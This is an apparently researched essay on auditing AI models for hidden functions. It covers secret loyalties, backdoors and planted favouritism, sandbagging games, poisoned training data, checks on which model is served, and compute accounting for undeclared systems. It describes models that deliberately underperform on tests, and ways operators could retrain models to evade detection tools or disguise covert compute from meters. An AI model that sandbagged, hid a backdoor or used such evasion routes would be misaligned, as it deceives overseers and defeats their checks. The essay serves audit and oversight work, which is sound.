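The agent was able to find hidden favouritism in models that gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. It rarely discovered this by asking questions, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs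 on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A similar method found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models when the auditor didn't know the politician, so it can expose a trigger, but not reliably.

The agent also overlooked available evidence. It never used the simple version of the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In another case, features connected with competitive programming appeared in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that checking a hypothesis is much easier than choosing the right one from many possibilities. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the experiment, and a stronger agent would probably overlook less evidence.

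These success rates overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit. Ten guesses are acceptable in a benchmark, but nine false accusations out of ten would be unacceptable when auditing a company. Every model tested also had something to find, so the experiment could not measure how often the agent would accuse a model with nothing hidden.

### Hidden capabilities and false alarms

An operator might also want a model to look less capable than it is, perhaps to avoid rules that apply to dangerous systems. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on tests "sandbagging". *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models, two of which hid part of their ability. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging,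 using scores on tasks such as science questions and hacking exercises.

After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and missed Cedar, a model that was sandbagging on many tasks, which they called "the only model that should be deployed". They may have exaggerated their confidence because the scoring rules rewarded doing so, but they still ranked the models very poorly.

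The auditors wrongly suspected an innocent model called Yew because it made more mistakes than they expected from a model of its size. Yew was a copy of a small, weak model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The team preparing the models had also given some of them harmless habits, such as using double negatives, which set off the probes for deception. The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks, but after so many false alarms the auditors did not trust them.

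The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each task, they trained a model on a single correct example and looked for a jump in its score. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors also became less suspicious of one innocent model. But they stopped suspecting Oak, the other sandbagging model, which they had correctly suspected earlier, and got two out of five right. Oak hid its ability only in hacking exercises, and the auditors ran out of time before trying the method on those. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

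A jump in score does not prove that anyone hid the ability, since a model that nobody had trained to hide anything also gained 10 points on science questions this way. But an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could become can report its score after training without proving why it was lower before. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to developers as a precaution. An auditor needs permission to train the model and a correct example of the task. For a task such as designing a weapon, somebody would have to produce that example safely.

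The game had only ten models, including five from an easier trial round, so it cannot give reliable detection rates. It was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because the rules forbade the first team from training its models specifically to defeat white-box detectors, which a dishonest operator could do.

### Reading the training data

Training data can show where a hidden function came from even when the model gives no sign of having one. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations from one to five for how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data had been planted to create loyalty to a politician, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted ones. When the planted share was a sixteenth, three of five were, and at a thirty-second, one of three. Questioning the models trained on these mixtures worked far less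 well. Even with the politician's name, no method got a revealing answer more than once in 30 attempts.

Real training data is much larger. Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* (2026) cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. It also estimates that a leading model with five trillion weights might train on 100 trillion tokens, the pieces a model divides text into. At about 1,150 tokens per document, that would be 87 billion documents. If only 250 were malicious, an auditor would need to read about a billion documents at random to have a 95% chance of coming across one.

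An automated filter could read all the training data. But Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of malicious text, an attacker could get enough past it to plant a hidden function by making 0.0003% of the training data malicious. They also know of no technique for detecting some kinds of malicious training data designed to look harmless. An operator planting its own function would find it even easier, because it could switch off its filters.

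The auditor therefore has to search selectively. She can start with the later stages of training, where companies use smaller amounts of data to shape how a model behaves, and search that data for the names of people and organisations on her list of suspects. If the model has done something odd, she can look for training examples that might have caused it. A broad loyalty should generally leave more training examples to find than a password, since Lamerton and Roger needed many times more examples to plant a loyalty than to plant a simple backdoor.

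She also has to check that the data is complete, because an operator could withhold the few files that matter, and neither she nor her filter would find anything wrong with the rest. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies record where each piece of data came from, which model generated any artificial data, and every change or filter applied to the data. They also recommend saving copies of the weights during training, together with the batch of data and the random numbers used at each step, so that an auditor could compare a model before and after a suspicious batch. Saving all of this at every step would take an enormous amount of storage, and repeating a training run exactly is difficult, so they call for more research on both problems.

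### How much is a clean result worth?

The value of a clean result depends on how often the method detects a hidden function when one exists. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden function, and her method detects half of such functions and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers her estimate to about 5%. If the method detects only 17% of them, her estimate falls to about 8%. If the method cannot detect the function at all, her estimate should stay at 10%, however long the audit took.

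An auditor can't assume that her tools will detect hidden functions at the rate reported in an experiment. Researchers choose the functions they study and publish the tools that find them. An operator can run the same tools before the audit and, if they reveal a hidden function, retrain the model until they no longer do. The tools would then detect far fewer of that operator's functions than the published rate suggests. For the same reason, the auditor should keep some of her tests private and choose them only after the operator has handed over the model.

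A positive finding can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the model repeatedly favours one person over comparable people, other auditors can rerun the conversations, and the operator has to explain the result. The explanation might be innocent, as xAI said it was for Grok 4, but auditors don't have to estimate how many other tests might have missed something. An audit of the weights can therefore catch a careless operator, but it is less able to show that a careful operator has hidden nothing.

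### Could better tools settle the question?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. *ServeGuard* (2026) reports that later results have strengthened the case, and cites them as a reason to work on blocking hidden functions rather than detecting them.

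The proof assumes that some mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The version for auditors with white-box access covers only two simple kinds of model, both very different from a large language model. The version for auditors with black-box access applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The theorem therefore does not establish that white-box audits of today's AI systems must fail, but it does make it unwise to promise that better tools will eventually find everything.

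*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) identifies a simple class of models, small decision trees, for which defending against a backdoor can be faster than learning the model from scratch. It also discusses methods that repair certain simple functions without first determining whether they contain a backdoor. Such repairs could protect a customer who controls her own copy of a model. They would be less useful to an auditor, who has to report whether the operator hid something and usually cannot make the operator run the repaired version.

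An auditor could also check how the operator trained the model instead of searching the finished weights. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for a trainer to prove that it followed an agreed procedure on agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone can plant a backdoor. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself, which is already extremely expensive for a leading model.

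The method also works best when the trainer only supplies computing power and follows someone else's instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues say the problem is considerably harder when the trainer supplies the expertise as well. The operator of a master system chooses the data, designs the training and runs it. Even with a perfect record of the training, the auditor would have to judge whether those choices were honest, because an operator could plant a secret loyalty by following its own written procedure exactly.

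## How can an auditor confirm that the audited model is the one in use?

An operator can show an auditor one model and run another. The company in the running example might give the auditor a clean copy of its assistant while customers use a copy with a secret loyalty. It might also serve the same weights the auditor examined but change other parts of the system, such as the standing instructions, a rule that routes some users to a different model, or an adapter (a small set of extra weights loaded with a model to modify it). Even honest operators change their products often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

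Ordinary customers face a similar problem. Many use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests, and they see only the text that comes back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might bill for one model and secretly run a cheaper one, or reroute requests to a different version when the advertised one is busy. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the right model, or mix answers from the two models at random. Much of the research on detecting substitution deals with providers who want to save money, which generally means diverting a lot of traffic to a noticeably different model. An operator with a hidden function may need to divert very little traffic, and to an almost identical model.

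The operator publishes a commitment to the model and its configuration, auditors examine that version, and the operator then shows that later answers came from it.

### Fixing the version before the audit

A commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The operator publishes the string for its weights, and the auditor recomputes it from the copy she receives. If the operator later uses different weights, their string will not match the published one.

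For large models, the operator can split the file into blocks, hash each block, and then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the operator later reveal one block and prove that it belongs to the committed file without revealing the rest.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights, so a commitment to the weights alone could not have distinguished them. The operator also has to commit to the rest of the configuration, including any adapters. The auditor would then keep receiving new commitments and have to decide which changes require further review. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one fails.

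Customers also need a trustworthy source for the published string. A customer who gets it only from the service being tested has no independent way to identify the model, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The auditor could solve this by printing the string in her own report.

There are four main ways to connect an answer to the committed version:

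| Method | Cost | What can go wrong | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison of outputs | Hundreds or thousands of ordinary requests | A similar model passes, or an honest one fails | Whoever holds the reference copy |
| Recomputing sampled requests | Usually less than the original computation, for each request in the sample | Numerical noise hides a change or causes a false alarm | Whoever controls the machine that repeats the work |
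| Hardware attestation | Little repeated computation, but suitable chips and software | Someone tampers with the chip or steals its key | The chipmaker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Roughly 70 to 95 times the usual chip time in the largest public prototype | The checking program contains an error | Cryptographers and whoever checked the code |

### Comparing the text

The auditor can send the same questions to the public service and to a reference copy of the audited model, then test whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. After the audit, she needs only an ordinary account from the operator. However, honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. If she treats every difference as evidence of a substituted model, she will wrongly accuse many honest providers.

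*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by looking for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from commercial services, including 26 honest services that ran one of two openly available models. The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each honest service. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute model that answered 10% of requests.

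This is impressive for a method that uses only text, but an auditor who ran such a test weekly at a 6.9% false-alarm rate would accuse an honest operator three or four times a year. The substitutes were also different models from the advertised ones. A copy of the assistant with an added backdoor would pass, because its ordinary answers would match the original's.

### Recomputing a random sample

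An auditor who can rerun requests has much better evidence. The operator logs each request and answer, along with a compact record of the model's internal calculations, and commits to the log. The auditor then picks entries at random and reruns them with the committed weights. The auditor has to pick them after the operator commits, because an operator that knew the sample in advance could use the audited model for those requests only.

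Suppose the operator sends 1% of requests to another model and the auditor recomputes the responses to 300 requests. By the sampling rule from the previous section, her chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The sample now comes from real traffic, so she does not have to invent a question that triggers the diversion.

The calculation assumes that recomputing a diverted request always exposes it. If the check recognises only half of diverted requests, the auditor's chance of catching at least one falls to about 78%. If it wrongly flags one honest request in 1,000, she has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm among 300. If the operator diverts only one request in a million, perhaps only those from government ministers, she would need about three million recomputations for the same 95% chance of catching one. She could greatly reduce that number by sampling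 separately from the accounts that somebody would most want to influence, provided that the log identifies them correctly.

Numerical noise causes both kinds of error. Computers round most of the numbers in a model, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that results can change with the software that does the arithmetic and with the number of requests a chip handles together. The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next words are almost tied, they can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that word may change too.

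The problem is worse if an operator uses several kinds of chip. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, an Anthropic co-founder says the company serves Claude on four chip families, each with its own software. An auditor who reran a request on a different family could get different text even if Anthropic had not changed the model.

A good check therefore feeds the recorded answer through the model and compares the internal numbers at each step with those from the original run, allowing for small differences. This is faster than having the model write the answer again, because the model can process all the recorded words at once instead of producing them one after another. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind that stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the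 numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even when the original run and the check used different types of chip.

A copy with a hidden function might still stay within the tolerance on ordinary requests. The auditor would then catch it only if her sample included a request on which the function was active. Such requests may make up much less of the traffic than the operator diverts to the copy.

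The auditor also has to rerun the model on a machine that she has inspected and controls, located on the operator's premises, because the operator could fake the result if it did the rerun itself.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work further. The operator commits to a record of the whole computation, and the auditor checks only a few randomly chosen paths through it. On the 7-billion-weight model Llama 2, producing this evidence took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. This adds another layer of sampling, so the auditor can miss a false step even in a request she checks.

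### Asking the hardware

Attestation uses a chip to provide evidence of what a machine is running. When the machine starts, its hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. That software can then hash the model's weights and sign each answer. The auditor checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the hashes with those of the version she examined.

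Attestation works with ordinary arithmetic, random word choice and long conversations. It can also cover the instructions, filters and routing program if they run inside the protected part of the machine, so it is the most practical way to check a whole configuration. The machine computes each answer only once, so attestation should take much less computation than a cryptographic proof. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, describes attestation as available now and mentions Google's Private AI Compute as a service that already uses it.

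The same post warns that Nvidia's stated protection for its widely used H100 AI chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That exception is much more serious in an audit than in most commercial uses. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the technology as a way to protect its weights and its users' data, which mainly means keeping intruders out. In an audit for hidden functions, the operator under suspicion owns the building and can spend months alone with the chips. A government operator might also be able to order a chipmaker to hand over a signing key. Tamper-evident seals and unannounced inspections would help, but the auditor would then be relying on guards and cameras as well as on the chip.

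### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Here, it proves that the committed weights produced this answer from this prompt, without revealing the weights.

Running a model mostly involves multiplication and addition. In simplified form, the prover records the intermediate numbers and encodes them as polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. If every step is correct, certain equations between these polynomials hold for every value of x. If any step is wrong, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d values of x. The checker tests the equation at a random value from an enormous range (about 2^124 values for most tests in Sable), so a false equation almost never passes.

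The commitment prevents the operator from inventing weights that fit the answer, because the operator has to show that the value it reports for the weights' polynomial at the random point agrees with the weights it committed to. The random point can come from a hash of everything the operator has already fixed, so no checker has to be present when the proof is made, and anyone can check a stored proof later.

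Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. Ong and colleagues cited an estimate that proving 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running the model.

Anthropic released a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026, in a research post by Roy Rinberg and colleagues called *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the main figures:

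- One H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds.
- Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the same model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

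An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as described in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds. Attestable, a start-up, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code. Anthropic has published its code, so outsiders can test its figures, but it is also one of the operators that such a system would check.

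### The arithmetic has to match

FlashProve proves answers from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every chip. Commercial services normally use rounded fractions, so the two versions sometimes produce different words. Solberg reports that the most likely next token differed between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Over a long answer, at least one difference is almost certain. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored answers from an ordinary version matched the whole-number model's most likely token at every position. An honest operator would therefore fail a check that required a match at every position, unless it served customers the whole-number version.

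A looser setting accepts some words that were not the model's first choice, within limits, but the proof then does not establish how the text was produced. FlashProve also cannot check random word choice, which most chatbots use. By default, each proof covers only one generated token. Solberg adds that a truncated answer passes as a complete shorter one, so an operator could remove a final warning without failing the check.

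Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole answer, including random choices and the point at which the model stops. On one graphics chip, it proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. It also handled 16,384 tokens, whereas FlashProve stops at 1,024. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that roughly 20,000 of them would reveal the weights of a closed model. He therefore recommends Sable for auditors of models whose weights are already public. Recomputing a request is much cheaper than proving it, but a Sable proof lets the auditor check the request without running the model.

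Sable also gives some idea of how exact arithmetic would affect a model's speed and quality. Its whole-number version wrote text as fast as a common compressed version when serving one user, and at 79% of that speed when serving 32. It took 2.7 times as long to read the prompts for those 32 users. On standard text, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 8.3% worse than the original's. An operator could probably accept the speed, but would be reluctant to sell a weaker model for the sake of an audit.

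In *FlashProve-Next*, independent researcher Song (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off by proving answers from ordinary services without changing how they run, including their random choices. Song also wants the proofs to cover hidden instructions, numerical precision and the amount of reasoning a customer has paid for. This is much closer to what an auditor of a secret system needs. However, one demonstration took 450 seconds of chip time on a model with only 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not yet shown that the faster version of the method is fully zero-knowledge.

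### Proving only some of the answers

An auditor can demand proofs for a random sample of answers after the operator has committed to its log, and count a missing proof as a failure. An operator is unlikely to prove every answer, because that would take 72 times the normal compute. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, and the auditor could check the proofs in about 85 minutes. She would have the same 95% chance of catching an operator that diverts 1% of requests as with recomputation, without handling the weights.

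The operator would still have to serve the whole-number version to everyone, because it must not know which requests the auditor will choose. The prototype's limit of 1,024 tokens also excludes most real conversations and almost all work by AI agents. Recomputation or attestation is therefore better for a commercial service today. Zero-knowledge proofs would be most useful when the checker cannot be trusted with the weights, such as a foreign government or a competitor's auditor.

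An error in the checking program could undermine all of this. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. However, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code agree. Ticong notes that Anthropic calls the code an unmaintained research artefact and has announced no plan to use it in its commercial Claude services.

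The auditor must check for hidden instructions separately, even if the code is perfect. A proof connects an answer to a complete prompt, including any text the operator adds before the user's question. The auditor must see that text or have a proof that it matches the committed instructions. Otherwise, the operator could tell the audited model to favour the operator's chief executive and still produce a valid proof of the biased answer.

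### A matching model can still have a hidden function

All four methods can at best show which model ran. If the auditor missed a backdoor that responds to a password, the operator can commit to those weights and pass every later check, including the check on an answer that the backdoor produced.

The commitment is still useful in that case because it preserves evidence. If the law or a contract requires the operator to keep the committed weights, an auditor with better tools can examine the same model a year later. A customer who catches the assistant favouring the chief executive can also prove which version wrote the answer, so the operator cannot blame a faulty copy or a forged screenshot.

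The methods also cover only requests that enter the logged channel. The auditor can partly test whether any requests bypass it by sending some from accounts that nobody can connect with her and checking that they all appear in the log. If the operator leaves out 1% of customers' requests at random, 300 such test requests again give her about a 95% chance of noticing. She cannot use this test on an account open only to the chief executive, or on a model running on a separate group of servers that keeps no log. To find those, she has to look for the chips and electricity they use.

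## How can an auditor detect a system that was never declared?

Every check described so far starts with a model the operator has handed over, so none can find a second model running in another building.

Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material it declared. The agency did this for years without finding a serious violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings close to those the IAEA had been visiting.

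The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can sign on top of their existing agreements with the agency. A country that signs has to declare far more, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment equipment, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces to collect particles of uranium. They can therefore look for signs of undeclared activity as well as check what the country declared.

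### From uranium to chips

Much of the work on finding undeclared AI systems builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which takes the IAEA as a model. Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, just as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Inspectors can't judge the purpose from the equipment, but they can find out who has it and ask how it has been used.

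This is practical because very few companies can make advanced AI chips, and an operator that can hide a data centre would still struggle to build a secret chip factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

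The comparison with uranium has other weaknesses. Enrichment can leave particles that inspectors find years later, but a training run leaves no residue in the building once the operator deletes the files. The amount of material needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling, by a factor of about three a year according to an estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The operator can also copy a finished model to other machines.

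The IAEA still needed outside help after it gained wider access. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. A company's auditor may lack both their help and the authority of a treaty.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the work that a set of chips could have done with the work the operator has declared. The auditor starts by having the operator list every AI chip it owns or rents, with serial numbers and locations. She then checks the list against the chipmaker's sales records and visits a random sample of the chips to check their locations.

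The auditor then needs a log of what the chips did. Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software, or firmware, should save a fingerprint of part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. The operator would keep the data, settings and intermediate weights from every training run. An auditor who found a fingerprint on a chip could ask for the records of the matching run and repeat parts of the training to check that they are genuine. A less demanding version would use the records that data centres already keep of who ran which job, on which chips and for how long.

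The auditor adds up the chip-hours in the logs and subtracts them from the total available. Suppose the company in the running example has 100,000 chips and the audit covers 30 days. The total available is then 100,000 × 30 × 24 = 72 million chip-hours. If the logs account for 95% of that, 3.6 million chip-hours remain, equivalent to 5,000 chips running for the full 30 days.

To see what the operator could have done in that time, she converts the hours into operations. Shavit uses a speed of 10^15 operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, the missing hours allow:

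3.6 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations

That is about a quarter of the computation that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, developers could have matched GPT-4 with a quarter of its computation about 15 months later. A 5% gap could therefore now hide the training of a quite capable model, but probably not of a new frontier system from scratch, since leading companies now use far more computation than GPT-4 took.

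The gap doesn't show that anyone trained such a model. Chips break down, wait between jobs and repeat work after a crash, and engineers run many small experiments that they may not record properly. The auditor has to find out which chips the missing hours belong to. If the hours are spread thinly across every building, ordinary waste is a likely explanation. If 5,000 neighbouring chips account for nearly all of them, she should ask for those machines' storage and network records, because a large training run normally saves big files and moves a lot of data between chips. An operator who expects these checks could spread out the hidden work, though this would slow it somewhat.

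When the gap is small, the auditor gets an upper limit on what the operator could have secretly trained on these chips, a limit that no test of a declared model could give her.

### Changes too small to show up

Many hidden functions take almost no computation to add. The operator can plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty in a model it has already declared by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on a small set of examples).

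A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning a model with five trillion weights on 100 million tokens would then take 3 × 10^21 operations. At the speed assumed above, that is about 2,100 chip-hours, or 0.003% of the company's monthly total. More than 1,700 such jobs would fit in the unexplained 3.6 million chip-hours. Even if the logs accounted for 99.9% of the month's work, more than 30 would fit in the remainder.

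Using a hidden model can also take little compute. A few executives could run an unrestricted copy of a declared model on a handful of servers, with no new training. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when few people use it.

This limit is partly deliberate. Shavit argues that enforcing rules on small training jobs would require governments to watch what people do on their own computers, which he considers unethical. I don't think this is a strong objection to auditing a company that owns 100,000 AI chips. Its auditor could ask for a record of every job, however short, and check the small ones for training on a model that is supposed to be finished. But if the operator left such a job out of the record, the total would not reveal the omission.

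### Could the operator fake the totals?

The operator could avoid leaving a gap in the records by making the declared work look slower than it was. If a training run achieved 50% of the chips' top speed but the operator recorded 30%, the run needed only 60% of the logged hours. The other 40% were free for hidden work, and the totals still match.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor should calculate for herself how long the declared work ought to have taken:

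chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × best realistic efficiency)

This removes the benefit of pretending to be inefficient, but it penalises companies that really are. If the auditor assumes 50% efficiency and an honest company managed 40%, a fifth of the hours it logged will look unexplained. Efficiency ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the kind of work, so she needs to estimate it separately for each kind. Baker and colleagues propose giving inefficient companies technical help, which would demand a lot of an auditor.

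The auditor could also put her own meter on the power supply. Every computation uses energy, and a meter outside the chip doesn't depend on software that the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation such a meter could miss if the operator tried to disguise it.

Hidden work is hard to detect from energy use because the energy an operation uses varies. On Nvidia's A100 chip, operations on 16-bit numbers use between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the values of the numbers. The auditor has to accept any total that the declared work could have produced. An operator can therefore do its declared work at the low end of this range and use the energy it saves for hidden work. Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the operator could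 hide about two of them for each declared operation.

The hidden work also has to fit on the chip. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the time. The chip can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so in the remaining 58% it could do 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

That figure is an upper limit based on the energy used to multiply zeros, which would not train anything useful. But a schedule that Kimpson and colleagues built to match the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. With the most extra checks they considered, including rerunning the declared work under known conditions, the upper limit fell to 0.059. If that fraction applied to the 100,000 chips in the example, the meter could not rule out about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations, three times what the gap in the logs allowed.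 The measurements come from individual A100s, so the fraction may be quite different for newer chips or a whole data centre.

Power meters work better against cruder lies, such as claiming that a row of chips is idle while running it at full speed. An idle A100 drew less than 100 watts in these tests, so the auditor would notice the extra power.

An auditor may learn more from how power use changes over time than from the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers an operator that secretly trains a model on machines it says are answering users. Unlike answering users, training produces a regular rhythm in the power supply. But a filter that blocks a narrow band of frequencies around that rhythm can remove it without changing the rest of the power trace. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines the current going into the chips themselves,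 using recordings in which training is hidden among declared requests.

None of these methods can yet support an accusation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Climate simulations and financial models can keep chips busy for weeks, as AI training can.

Tampering with the chips themselves is harder to rule out remotely. Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's logging firmware, and the same problem affects attestation. Most such attacks leave physical marks on the chip, so he relies on inspectors to notice them. Inspectors need to find only one compromised or incriminating chip from each large run. For a company with 100,000 H100s, he calculates that inspecting about 770 a year would give a 90% chance of catching a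 run of well over 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would take more than 24,000 inspections a year.

### Chips that are not on the list

An accurate inventory can still leave out chips that the operator rents or has registered in someone else's name. FTX's hidden debt was in an account that Bankman-Fried attributed to a Korean friend, and an AI company could similarly rent computing power abroad through a subsidiary or a friendly investor.

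The auditor should therefore ask for the operator's cloud contracts and confirm them directly with the cloud companies. She can also compare the contracts with payments from the operator's bank accounts. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 3.6 million missing hours would cost $7.2 million, which an accountant should be able to find. These checks might miss the fine-tuning job, because it would cost only about $4,200 and an employee could put that on a credit card.

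Chip purchases are useful evidence because the seller keeps its own record of them. A new data centre also needs cooling equipment, transformers and network hardware, and Baker and colleagues recommend seeking information from the companies that supply them. An operator can forge its own invoices, but it would need help to make its suppliers' records match.

An undeclared system is harder to find when the work is split between sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, instead of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30% more, they expect a government could easily afford it. If several companies lent chips to the same run, an audit of any one of them might find only a small gap. Shavit proposes monitoring all the chip owners together, which an auditor hired by one company cannot do.

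Satellites can help find large data centres, which need conspicuous cooling equipment and power lines. Infrared images may also show their waste heat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers it unlikely that any large data centres currently rely on buried power lines, and adds that governments can share electricity data more easily than most other intelligence.

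Smaller sites are much less visible. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The 5,000 chips that would account for the gap in the example need about 6 megawatts, so this classifier might well have missed them.

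These figures apply only if nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, we cannot rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They cite Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace most of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

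*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide computing under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it. Baker and colleagues point out that the operator might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in building such sites, and that the company's staff could then expose the site.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. They think monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where the operator is usually less able to hide things than a foreign state. But the company's auditor would still need somebody, probably the government, to require chip sellers and cloud companies to answer her questions.

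### How much access would this take?

Inspecting a data centre in person requires no new technology. An inspector can count chips, compare the rooms with the building plans, and look for power cables or generators that bypass the meter. Cameras can then show whether anyone moves the chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often replace technical methods that are still years away.

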